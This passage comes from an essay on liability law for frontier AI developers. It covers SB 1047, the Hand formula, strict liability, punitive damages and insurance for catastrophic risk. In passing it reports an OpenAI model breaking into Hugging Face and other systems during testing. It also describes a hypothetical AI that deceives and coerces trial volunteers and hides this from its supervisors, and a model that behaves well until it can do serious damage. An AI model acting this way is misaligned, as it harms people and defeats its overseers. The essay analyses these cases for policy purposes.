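The count is good evidence that judges rarely use Hand's algebra, but weaker evidence that they ignore the considerations behind it. In *Pike v. Frank G. Hough Co.* (1970), a machine-design case, the California Supreme Court said that reasonable care involves balancing the likelihood and gravity of harm against "the burden of the precaution which would be effective to avoid the harm". These are the formula's three factors, though the court did not say to multiply likelihood by gravity. Wright accepts that judges sometimes describe the test in this way,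 but argues that they almost always decide cases on other grounds. Settling the dispute would require rereading a great many cases, and people who already favour one theory tend to read the cases as supporting it.

Wright's moral objection is that the formula ignores who benefits and who gets hurt. It treats a company that risks strangers' lives for its own profit just like a person who takes the same risk for his own benefit and bears it himself. Most people see a difference. Wright says they think it unjust to create a substantial risk to others, without their acceptance, merely for personal gain, even if the gain is larger than the expected loss. He suggests that the Restatement's drafters had a more limited test in mind. They would have excused the risks of a socially valuable activity only if those risks

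- were not too serious;
- were necessary for a benefit that the people at risk, or everyone in society, wanted;
- were as low as feasible without significantly impairing that benefit;
- were significantly outweighed by the benefit.

Wright's test leads to a different result in the first version of the $20 million example. Under the Hand formula, the developer can skip monitoring because it saves only $2.5 million. Under Wright's test, the developer has to reduce the risk as far as it can without making the model much less useful. It would probably have to monitor, since monitoring hardly affects honest users and a developer with billions of dollars of revenue can afford it. The two tests lead to the same result in the version with 1,000 deaths. The results might differ again for a model that could kill a million people, since under Wright's test that risk could be too serious however useful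 the model was.

His objection also matters in practice because, as Wright notes, companies thought to have traded other people's safety for their own gain often have to pay punitive damages, which SB 1047 allowed the attorney general to seek. Suppose a developer's memo calculates that monitoring would cost $20 million and prevent $2.5 million in expected harm, and so recommends doing nothing. On Posner's account the memo is a good defence, but a jury might treat it as the worst document in the case. The company's lawyers would probably advise against writing it. That would be a pity, because a regulator has good reason to want developers to think carefully about which precautions are worth their cost.

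Ramakrishnan's view partly resolves the dispute. He thinks justice between the injurer and the victim is central to tort law, but that it may matter much less when the risk is gigantic, as with a biological catastrophe. He finds it plausible that preventing harm and benefiting society as a whole matter more at that scale. He adds that someone who believes in individual rights can also object to a liability rule that deprives third parties of useful defensive tools. His view suits frontier AI bills fairly well, since they address disasters with many victims. It does not fully answer Wright, because a large number of victims does not obviously make it fairer to impose the risk on them.

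Some economists doubt the formula too. Markovits points out in *Tort-Related Risk Costs and the Hand Formula for Negligence* that the standard version counts only the expected loss. Precautions can also make losses less variable, and people value that. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $13 billion has an expected loss of $13 million, but most people would pay more than that to avoid it if they had to bear the loss themselves. Counting the cost of bearing risk would usually strengthen the case for precautions against rare disasters. It would probably not justify the monitoring in the first version of the example, which needs another $17.5 million of value to break even.

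### What California tells its jurors

California's standard negligence instruction uses the standard of a reasonably careful person and does not include the formula. The notes that Nakase Wade reproduces with it quote the state's supreme court, which requires care "commensurate with the risk". That phrase covers the probability (P) and severity (L) of harm but does not mention the burden of precautions (B). The notes to another Judicial Council of California instruction quote the observation that courts have mostly "fixed no standard of care" more precise than the reasonably prudent person.

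The state's instructions for particular kinds of case are more specific. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1001. Basic Duty of Care* (2025), which covers unsafe property, lists the likelihood and seriousness of harm among the factors that jurors may consider. Under CACI No. 1221, which covers negligence in designing or making a product, jurors "should balance" what the defendant knew or should have known about the likelihood and severity of harm against "the burden of taking safety measures". These are the three quantities in the Hand formula, although jurors do not have to put numbers on them or multiply likelihood by severity.

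New Mexico's version for product suppliers leaves out the burden of precautions, so jurors have to decide for themselves when the supplier has done enough. According to the New Mexico Supreme Court's *13-1404. Ordinary care* (2025), the care required increases with the danger that the supplier should foresee, which depends on how likely an injury is and how serious it could be.

If a court had borrowed a jury instruction to interpret SB 1047, its choice of instruction might have depended on whether an AI model is a product. Ramakrishnan says no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. A developer would usually prefer the product instruction because it mentions the burden of precautions, but that instruction could also help the attorney general. A jury that carefully weighed harm against burden would find it hard to excuse a company for saving $20 million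 when 1,000 lives were at stake.

SB 1047's wording is closest to New Mexico's instruction. At least for cybersecurity, it expressly required more care when the risk was greater, and it identified the harms that mattered. It permitted a court to weigh the burden on the developer and the benefits to the public, but did not require it to. Under this text, a judge could have held either that no developer has to spend $20 million to save $2.5 million, or that any company rich enough to train a frontier model should have paid for the monitoring. The Legislature could have settled the question by copying the balancing sentence from California's product instruction, or by stating that cost was irrelevant, as Congress did for one step of the chemical law.

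SB 53 also links care to risk without mentioning the burden. Ramakrishnan quotes its finding that safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this language appears only in the findings, which do not impose a duty. "Proportional" does not quite match the formula either. If a developer has already taken every precaution that would make a difference, doubling the risk does not mean it should spend twice as much on safety, though it may mean it should not release the model.

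## Does negligence work when the loss is vast and its probability unknown?

The calculations so far assume that a court knows how likely a disaster is and that the developer can pay for it. Both assumptions are doubtful for an attack that could kill a million people. No AI model has caused such an attack, so courts have no past cases from which to estimate its probability, and the damages would ruin any company that had to pay them. Some critics add that negligence law cannot fault a company for building a dangerous model in the first place.

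Some of these problems come from the standard of reasonable care, while others come from enforcing it through lawsuits after harm has occurred. Strict liability, the usual alternative, changes the standard but still relies on lawsuits.

### A probability with no track record

A railway can count the fires its engines cause, but a developer has no similar record for biological attacks. The experts in the earlier example put the yearly chance of one between one in a million and one in a thousand. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and would halve the chance of an attack that kills a million people. At $13 million per death, the loss from such an attack is $13 trillion.

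| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Expected saving per year | Does the developer owe the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $6.5 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 65,000 | $100 million | Breaks even |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $6.5 million | No |

A thousandfold disagreement about P makes a thousandfold difference to the saving, and here it reverses the result.

Richard Posner wrote a book about such risks, *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). The economist Weitzman quotes him as saying that the probability of a catastrophe is often unknown, as with bioterrorism, and that this makes a rational response difficult. According to Parson's *The Big One* (2007), Posner still argued that a simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis is useful for assessing bioterrorism, asteroid impacts, climate change and particle accelerator accidents.

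A court can apply such a framework without knowing P by working backwards from the cost of the precaution. The $100 million safeguard breaks even at 1 in 65,000, so the court only has to decide whether the true chance is above or below that. If the credible estimates ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000, the experts' disagreement would not matter, because the safeguard would be worth buying on all of them. When the estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million, a safeguard that halves the risk is worth buying on every estimate if it costs less than $6.5 million a year, and on none if it costs more than $6.5 billion a year. Negligence can therefore require cheap precautions against a disaster of unknown probability, but whether it requires more expensive ones can depend on which estimate the court accepts.

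In those cases, a court must either average the estimates or decide which one is more likely to be correct, the same choice it faces under SB 1047's release ban. If it averages them, the $100 million safeguard passes the test even if there is only a 1.5% chance that the pessimists are right. The arithmetic is sound, but it gives plaintiffs a strong reason to look for one expert with an alarming estimate. Choosing the likelier estimate means ignoring even a 40% chance that the pessimists are right, which seems reckless with a million lives at stake.

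A court also has to compare costs and risks over the same number of years, because the chance of a loss depends on the period chosen. Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, discusses the flood that struck New Orleans in 2005. The Army Corps of Engineers had put its yearly chance at 0.33%, which comes to almost 10% over thirty years. A plaintiff would quote the larger figure and a defendant the smaller one.

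### A loss larger than the company

Suppose a developer has $50 billion of assets, and a precaution would cut the yearly chance of the $13 trillion loss by 1 in 100,000. The expected saving to society is $130 million a year. But the developer cannot lose more than $50 billion, so its expected liability falls by only $500,000 a year. If it had to pay for the disaster however careful it had been, and cared only about its own money, it would not spend even $1 million on the precaution.

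Negligence does somewhat better, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes no damages. If the yearly chance of the disaster was 1 in 10,000 before the precaution, the developer's total expected liability is $5 million a year, and taking the precaution might remove all of it. The developer would then spend up to $5 million on the precaution, ten times as much but still far below $130 million.

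Ramakrishnan relies on this advantage to defend negligence. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion of assets that can release its model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion of damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would ruin the company, so it has no financial reason to prefer the safer release. Under negligence, the company might persuade a jury that it had been careful if it chose the safer release. He adds that the company's lawyers could make this argument to its executives, but under strict liability they could not tell them that following best practice offered any protection.

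Ramakrishnan's more detailed example supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. A developer with $5 billion of assets faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programmes. He says negligence gives it a significant incentive to adopt the stronger two. The table adds up the costs in millions of dollars, assuming the developer cares only about money and courts make no mistakes.

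| Programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Price plus expected harm to society | Developer's total under strict liability | Developer's total if courts require "advanced" | Developer's total if courts require "comprehensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

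The Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, because the last $150 million of spending removes $800 million of expected harm. But a developer held to that standard would be better off buying the basic programme for $10 million and risking bankruptcy, as it would under strict liability. It buys the advanced programme only if the courts accept it as reasonable care. Negligence therefore improves on strict liability in this example only when courts ask for less care than the formula requires. A developer with enough assets, such as $50 billion, would choose the comprehensive programme under either rule.

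Insolvency can also make a company more dangerous after a disaster. A developer waiting for a judgment it cannot pay may take more risks, since it has little left to lose and might earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan worries that a frontier developer in this position would race even faster to build more powerful AI. Van der Merwe and colleagues also note that judges sometimes find ways to limit a company's liability for very large harms because they think enormous liability is unfair.

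### Disasters that leave no court

Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody can sue over human extinction, and that a smaller catastrophe could still stop the legal system from working. The developer's expected liability for such outcomes is therefore zero under any legal standard. Its executives have other reasons to avoid these outcomes, including their own survival, but the prospect of damages gives them no further reason. Liability can affect these risks only if a court imposes it before the disaster.

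### Can it be negligent to build the model at all?

Economists distinguish how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, which they call the activity level. Ramakrishnan cites the economist Steven Shavell's argument that negligence controls only care, while strict liability controls both. For example, the coal railway still causes $60,000 of expected fire damage a year after fitting spark arresters. If the line makes a profit of only $40,000, running it probably does more harm than good, unless its customers gain much more than they pay. The railway would keep the line running under negligence because it does not pay for these fires, but under strict liability it would lose $20,000 a year and close the line.

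Weil (2025) thinks AI has the same problem. *The Case for AI Liability* gives the example of an SUV that runs over a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to be similarly narrow with AI developers, asking whether they followed well-established safety practices but not whether anyone should have built such a model given how little people know about controlling it.

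Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Courts defer to society's acceptance of driving for pleasure, but society has not accepted the release of dangerous AI in the same way. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, a defence he thinks would invite punitive damages. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions.

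His reply works well for a model that is plainly too dangerous to release. It works less well for a model that helps millions of people but carries a small risk of catastrophe, because "too harmful for anyone to use" is a demanding test. It barely applies to decisions about pace and scale. A jury could find that a developer should not have released a particular model, but it would struggle to find that the developer should have trained three models that year instead of five.

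### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities that remain dangerous even when people do them carefully, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Lawyers call these abnormally dangerous or ultrahazardous. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the development of frontier AI the same way.

He imagines that OpenAI runs all the standard tests on a model, and a criminal then defeats its safeguards and uses it for a massive internet scam. He thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability for negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Under strict liability, OpenAI would pay. A developer that expects to pay has a reason to invent better safeguards, or to delay the release until somebody does, whereas reasonable care may require only the techniques that everyone already uses.

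Under strict liability, a court also doesn't need to estimate P, the probability of an accident, to decide whether a developer is liable. The developer makes its own estimate and pays if an accident happens. Weil considers this a major advantage when experts disagree so widely, because a legislature can adopt the rule without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. But developers disagree too. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of a "winner's curse", in which the companies that release models most eagerly are those that judge their own models safest, however irrationally. If five developers have equally dangerous models and only the most optimistic developer releases one, the public still faces the risk from that model.

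Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, questions whether developers know enough for strict liability to work as intended. Strict liability is meant to make the better-informed party use its knowledge. If developers do not know how to prevent harm at a sensible cost, it only penalizes them for building AI. Choi accepts that people who think AI is not ready for public release should still prefer strict liability. Weil would probably not object to the penalty either, since he aims partly to discourage releases that are too risky.

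In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other services during testing. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, writes that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. The known damage was fairly minor, as the data taken were answers to a test of hacking ability. Porcaro argues that safeguards on such models will always be imperfect, and that strict liability would spare judges and juries from interpreting cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires. He would hold the company hosting a model and the person using it jointly liable, so that a victim could recover the full loss from either.

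Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally used the doctrine for physical injury and property damage, not stolen data, and that it does not address fears about existential risk. His example also suits negligence better than he suggests, because by his own account OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards, and a victim might well have won by proving carelessness. Strict liability makes a difference when the developer was careful and the model escaped anyway.

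Ramakrishnan says courts have generally applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. That is not an obstacle in this incident, because OpenAI was running the model itself, but a developer whose customer misused a model would have a stronger defence. Developers could also argue that AI is now in common usage, since under the third Restatement an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous. A legislature could remove both obstacles.

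Ramakrishnan would still object that strict liability ignores benefits to other people, and he doubts that anyone can draw a clear line around abnormally dangerous abilities. The ability to attack a power grid without human help presumably qualifies, but it is less clear whether finding flaws in sophisticated code does, or finding flaws in simple code. He thinks the only sensible way to decide is to ask how much danger each ability creates and what justifies releasing a model that has it, which is already the test for negligence.

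He also argues that strict liability could encourage developers to publish model weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps records that can connect the model to an attack. If it publishes the weights, victims may never find out which model the attacker used. Both rules therefore give developers a reason to choose the riskier release, but under negligence they also have to consider that a jury might call that choice careless.

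Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. If a model did something egregious, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The developer could still try to show that it had taken reasonable care, so it would still have some incentive to take it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that bases the liability standard on the size of the harm. A frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did at least $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Existing negligence law would still cover smaller harms. A developer that published a model's weights would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for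 five years, although victims would still have to trace the harm to that model.

This avoids arguments about which abilities are dangerous, and it would help victims of a $2 billion disaster, because a large developer could afford to compensate them. But it applies strict liability only to large harms, which are the ones the developer is most likely to be unable to pay for. For the $13 trillion loss, the bill would still give the developer only a $500,000 incentive to take a precaution worth $130 million.

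### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's answer to insolvency is to make companies pay for catastrophic risks when they cause smaller harms. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes them seriously ill. Nobody intended the deception, and a system willing to do this might have done something much worse if it had waited for a better opportunity. A court would then proceed as follows:

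1. It awards ordinary compensation. If 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, the total is $10 million.
2. It estimates the uninsurable risk that someone took by deploying the system. Weil supposes a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion.
3. It adds this sum as punitive damages and divides it among the plaintiffs, so each receives another $20 million.

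According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay roughly the cost of the harm they expect to cause. An award of $2 billion achieves this only if every such deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million in punitive damages for creating $2 billion of risk, so the award would have to be $20 billion.

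The scheme therefore depends on how many near misses, or "warning shots", occur for each catastrophe. Weil says that with 1,000 warning shots, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times larger than the maximum insurable loss, but that with only 10, punitive damages probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. If the most a developer could pay in one case was $50 billion, covering a $13 trillion catastrophe would require at least 260 warning shots. That many seems plausible for fraud by misbehaving AI agents, but much less plausible for engineered pandemics, where the first successful attack may be the catastrophe.

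The scheme also brings back the problem of estimating P. If experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by a factor of a thousand, a jury could justify punitive damages of either $2 million or $2 billion in the drug trial. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is in a better position than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. Seeing the failure does help the jury judge that system, but one failure in a drug trial is weak evidence about the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster.

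Under existing law, punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of compensation, such as the multiple of 200 in the drug trial. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules but that legislation would be quicker and clearer. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* also suggests paying part of the award into an AI safety fund, which would reduce the windfall to plaintiffs without reducing the cost to the developer.

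Developers might also learn to prevent warning shots without preventing catastrophes. For example, a company might train its models not to deceive people in ways that lead to lawsuits, while doing little about a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage. Weil acknowledges that the cheapest ways to prevent small harms may not reduce the large risks as much, though he sees no strong reason to expect this.

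### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could deploy a model only if it convinced an insurer that the model was safe enough or persuaded investors to put up the money instead. This would help with the winner's curse, because an optimistic developer would have to persuade someone who stands to lose money if the developer is wrong. The developer would also start paying for the risk at release instead of years later.

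Insurance helps much less with the size of the loss. If the developer with $50 billion of assets also had $100 billion of cover, the precaution that cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 would save the developer and its insurer $1.5 million a year together. That is three times as much as before, but only about 1% of the $130 million benefit to society. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers typically insist on a cap and may find risks of such uncertain size impossible to insure. They add that some researchers doubt whether insurers monitor their customers as well as people often assume.

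The usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required nuclear operators to buy insurance and capped their liability. Weil rejects it as a model for AI because the public bears any loss above the cap. He thinks that may be tolerable for nuclear plants, which regulators know how to make safe, but not for AI. He is right that a cap weakens deterrence, but removing it would still leave no insurer able to pay $13 trillion.

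Other proposals would make more people liable. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes "shared residual liability", under which developers would bear part of the cost of one another's catastrophes and so have a reason to share safety techniques. If five developers with $50 billion each pooled their assets, the precaution would save them $2.5 million a year. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making a company's officers and directors personally liable for some catastrophes if they had not hired independent experts to investigate the risks. Their personal assets would not compensate many victims, but the risk of losing their own money may make them more careful. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough.

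### What only regulation before the harm can do

A regulator can require a precaution or refuse to permit a release without waiting for an injury. This affects some of the difficulties with negligence more than others.

| Difficulty | Does strict liability solve it? | Does regulation before the harm solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the probability | Partly. Courts do not need it to decide who pays, but developers need it to decide what to do | No. The regulator has to judge it too |
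| The loss exceeds the company's assets | No, and it can give less incentive for care than negligence | Yes. The regulator can require a precaution whatever the company could pay |
| No court survives to award damages | No | Yes, if the regulator acts in time |
| The model should not exist, or should come later | Yes, for harms the company can pay for | Yes, through licences or a ban |

Near-miss damages and insurance narrow the gaps in the middle column but do not close them for a catastrophe that comes without warning and costs far more than anyone can pay. Both sides of the liability debate accept this to some extent. Weil says that if warning shots turn out to be unlikely, governments may need an approval system like the one for new drugs. Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought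 they were emerging, and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks and empower independent parties to check.

Regulators would also be uncertain about P, and would have less information than developers. Weil argues that they would make some rules too strict and others too lax, and that no set of rules can make arbitrarily capable AI safe, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. His argument counts more against detailed technical rules than against requiring tests or stopping a particular release, because a regulator that does not know how to make a model safe can still see that the developer does not know either.

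A legislature can also keep the standard of reasonable care and enforce it earlier, as SB 1047 would have done by letting the attorney general seek an injunction. A court can order a developer to repair leaky containment before a disaster happens, and the order works the same way whether or not the developer could pay for the damage. But the judge would have to assess the probability of disaster without an accident to learn from, and would still have to decide how much care is reasonable.

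## How would a court tell whether a developer had taken reasonable care?

SB 1047 left "reasonable care" undefined, but it told courts what evidence to consider. Section 22606(b) of the California Legislature's final text listed four things as "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models;
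- how well and how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm.

All four concern the way a developer works. None covers what a precaution costs or how likely a disaster is, so the list contains neither B nor P. This is practical because a court can read a protocol, test records and internal messages even when experts disagree a thousandfold about the chance of an attack. But a developer could do well on all four and still release a model it should have held back. The developer with inconclusive tests might have had a good protocol, followed it exactly and investigated the risk better than any rival. The words "not conclusive" would have let a court call the release careless anyway, but nothing in the list would have helped it decide whether to do so.

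Fidelity is the easiest of the four to judge. If a protocol promises two weeks of testing by outside biologists and the developer allows four days, a court can see the problem without understanding biology. But judging fidelity alone would reward modest promises, since a developer that promised only four days would have kept its word. The court would then have to decide whether four days was enough, and the obvious comparison is with what other developers do.

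### When the whole industry is lax

Comparing developers with each other could excuse them all if they are equally careless. Learned Hand dealt with this problem fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*, in another case about barges, *The T.J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). Two tugs were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928. They passed a safe harbour in Delaware around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge.

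A weather station had broadcast a forecast of strong winds that evening, but neither tug heard it. The masters' own radio sets were not working, and the tugs' owner had not supplied any. Only one company on the coast routinely equipped its tugs with radios, but Hand still held the tugs liable. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

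Following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. Similarly, under SB 1047's third factor, a protocol comparable to other developers' was relevant but not conclusive.

The tug case was easier to decide than its reputation suggests. Hand found "no custom at all", since some tugs had radios and others did not, and he thought a court could at least say that the careful owners were right. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable. Four other tows had taken shelter that afternoon, partly because of an earlier and milder forecast, and Hand remarked that courts seldom get such good evidence of what impartial experts would do.

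Suppose five companies have comparably powerful models, and none of them checks whether cheap fine-tuning removes a model's refusals. A court could still find all five careless, even though their protocols are comparable, because the test exists and costs little. If one of them did run the test, the case against the other four would be much stronger, because in such a small industry a single careful company can do a lot to change what counts as reasonable.

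The comparison is less useful for judging precautions that nobody has developed yet. Choi writes that the law would not expect a reasonable developer to use cutting-edge research, especially if it is not well established in practice. An industry that spends too little on inventing safeguards could therefore meet the standard with the poor safeguards it has. Also, if the most advanced developer's model is far ahead of the others, there are no "comparably powerful" models to compare it with, even though that is when the risks are newest.

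Choi suggests that it might be better to hold AI developers to the standard for doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from an accepted practice of their profession. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority school is enough. He argues that AI practices are changing too fast for a single standard of reasonableness, and that experts would still have to explain in court what the custom is. The professional standard would protect a developer that made a defensible but unpopular choice. But it would also largely give up Hand's rule, and that seems too much to give up when a few competing companies set the custom and have done so for only a few years.

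### Standards and promises as evidence

A plaintiff trying to show that the industry lags behind can point to published standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. Its main example is NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI, which suggests that companies "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system whose risks are unacceptable. Leading developers had said publicly that AI could be dangerous, and their 2023 commitments to the White House named NIST's risk framework as a place to develop shared standards. Kierans and colleagues conclude that a developer without a plan to halt would breach its duty of care and be liable for the resulting damage, and they thought many developers had no such plan.

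They are right that a plaintiff could use the guidance as evidence, but their conclusion goes too far. Choi notes that complying with a standard is persuasive evidence of care but not automatic proof, and ignoring a voluntary standard is presumably no more decisive. The plaintiff would also have to show that the missing plan made a difference. A developer that had no idea its model was dangerous would not have used a plan even if it had written one.

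A plan to halt is also easier to check than most of NIST's framework, which consists largely of broad aims such as safety, fairness and resilience. Choi points out that the framework leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment" and that NIST acknowledges experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure these things. A developer could claim to follow such guidance while doing very little. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider NIST's guidance and industry best practice, so a developer would at least have needed to show that it had considered any recommendation it rejected.

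A company's own safety framework may be stronger evidence against it because it is more specific. Suppose a developer announces that it will not release any model that helps novices make pathogens until outside experts have tested the safeguards, and then releases one without the tests. The plaintiff would have little need to prove what other companies do, since the developer has said what it thinks is necessary. Kierans and colleagues say that companies cannot acknowledge catastrophic risks, promise precautions and then ignore them without risking legal consequences. Lawyers may respond by making the promises vaguer. SB 1047 would have discouraged this by making the quality of the developer's safety protocol a factor in judging reasonable care, and by requiring enough detail for an outsider to check compliance.

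### Judging care before and after an accident

SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for an injunction before any harm had occurred, but carelessness is harder to prove when nothing has gone wrong.

In the tug case, the court knew after the gale that the radios mattered, that one barge's steam pump had failed because its tubes burst, and that loose coal had clogged the pump on the other. An inspector at the dock in Virginia before the voyage would have faced a long list of possible defects without knowing which would matter. An attorney general who sues before any harm has occurred is in the same position. He can show that a developer broke its own protocol, but to show that the protocol was inadequate, he needs experts to testify that a precaution is necessary even though no accident has shown that it is.

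After an accident, the developer has the opposite problem, because people who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. MacCoun reports in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that most laboratory attempts to remove the bias have failed, although some evidence suggests that a defence lawyer's closing argument can reduce it. It's not clear that judges do much better than jurors. The psychologist Reid Hastie and the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that they do, but Lempert criticised their evidence in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, and MacCoun cites Lempert's view that their data show roughly the same bias in both groups.

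SB 1047's emphasis on process might have helped a little, because a jury that reads test results written before the release can see what the developer knew at the time. But the same records can also make the developer look worse.

### Viscusi's mock jurors

In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) tested how people react to a company that has weighed the cost of safety against lives. He surveyed 489 people eligible for jury service. In the main scenarios, a carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths by redesigning a vehicle's electrical system for $40 million, or $400 per vehicle. It chose not to, and people died. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since fixed the design. Each participant read one version of the story and the standard instructions on punitive damages, then said whether to award any and how much.

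The versions differed in what analysis the company had done. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) summarises the results and those of a follow-up study, in which 206 more people read two further versions.

| What the company did | Share who wanted punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, as the courts had | About the same | $3.5 million |
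| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the federal car safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company never used (sequel) | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had made the vehicle safer (sequel) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the regulator's method faced a median award ten times as large as the company that had done no analysis. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring. He argues that once the mock jurors saw that the company valued a life at $3 million, they felt they had to name a larger figure to change its behaviour. The jurors also paid little attention to the cost of the precaution. When Viscusi reduced the cost from $4 million to $1 million per life saved, 92% wanted punitive damages, and the median award was still $1 million.

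By the Hand formula, the company that used the regulator's figure was not negligent, because ten lives at $3 million each come to $30 million, less than the $40 million cost of the redesign. But the result depends on the figure used. By 2015 the Department of Transportation was using $9.1 million, which would value the ten lives at $91 million and make the redesign clearly necessary. Some of the mock jurors may have thought a life was worth more than the regulator did. That would explain why they punished the company, but not why they punished it more than a company that had never considered the question.

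MacCoun accepts the results but doubts that hindsight bias caused them. Everyone in the study knew that people had died, so that knowledge cannot explain why awards differed between versions of the story. He thinks the results may partly reflect a real conflict between cost-benefit analysis and ordinary ideas about blame, which is close to Wright's objection to the Hand formula. The study also has the usual weakness of a survey, since participants answered individually, without hearing a full trial or deliberating as a jury.

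Real verdicts suggest the effect also occurs outside surveys. In 1973 a General Motors engineer valued deaths from fuel fires at $200,000 each and calculated that preventing all such fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard about this memo in a case involving six people burned in a Chevrolet. The plaintiffs said moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car, and the jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror complained that people were "just like numbers" to the company. But Viscusi points out that the memo's main fault was setting the value of a life too low. At the $7 million per life economists were using by the time of the trial, the safer design was worth $77 per car. The jury was probably right about the fuel tank, even if its reasons and the size of its award are hard to defend.

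Viscusi believes such verdicts taught carmakers to stop doing these analyses. He notes that a 315-page report on General Motors' faulty ignition switches, which the company linked to more than a dozen deaths, mentioned no safety studies. The report described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed that something should be done but nobody intended to do it. The verdicts are a plausible cause, but a company can neglect safety for many other reasons.

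### Should a developer write down P?

Viscusi's results suggest that an AI developer has good reason to fear a memo like the one in which a developer rejected $20 million of monitoring because the monitoring would prevent only $2.5 million in expected harm. Even if the estimate of P was sensible, after an attack the plaintiffs' lawyers would use the memo to argue for punitive damages, because it shows that the developer knew about the risk.

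If the developer had written nothing, opposing lawyers would say it had never looked for risks. In Viscusi's study, the company with no analysis was punished almost as often as the one with an analysis, though less severely. Writing nothing would have been a worse choice under SB 1047 than it was for the carmaker, because the bill would have required an annual assessment of the risk that the protocol would fail, and a court would have had to consider how rigorously the developer had investigated and documented its risks. The developer could still have called the risk "low" without giving numbers, which would have been legally safer but would have made the assessment less useful to others.

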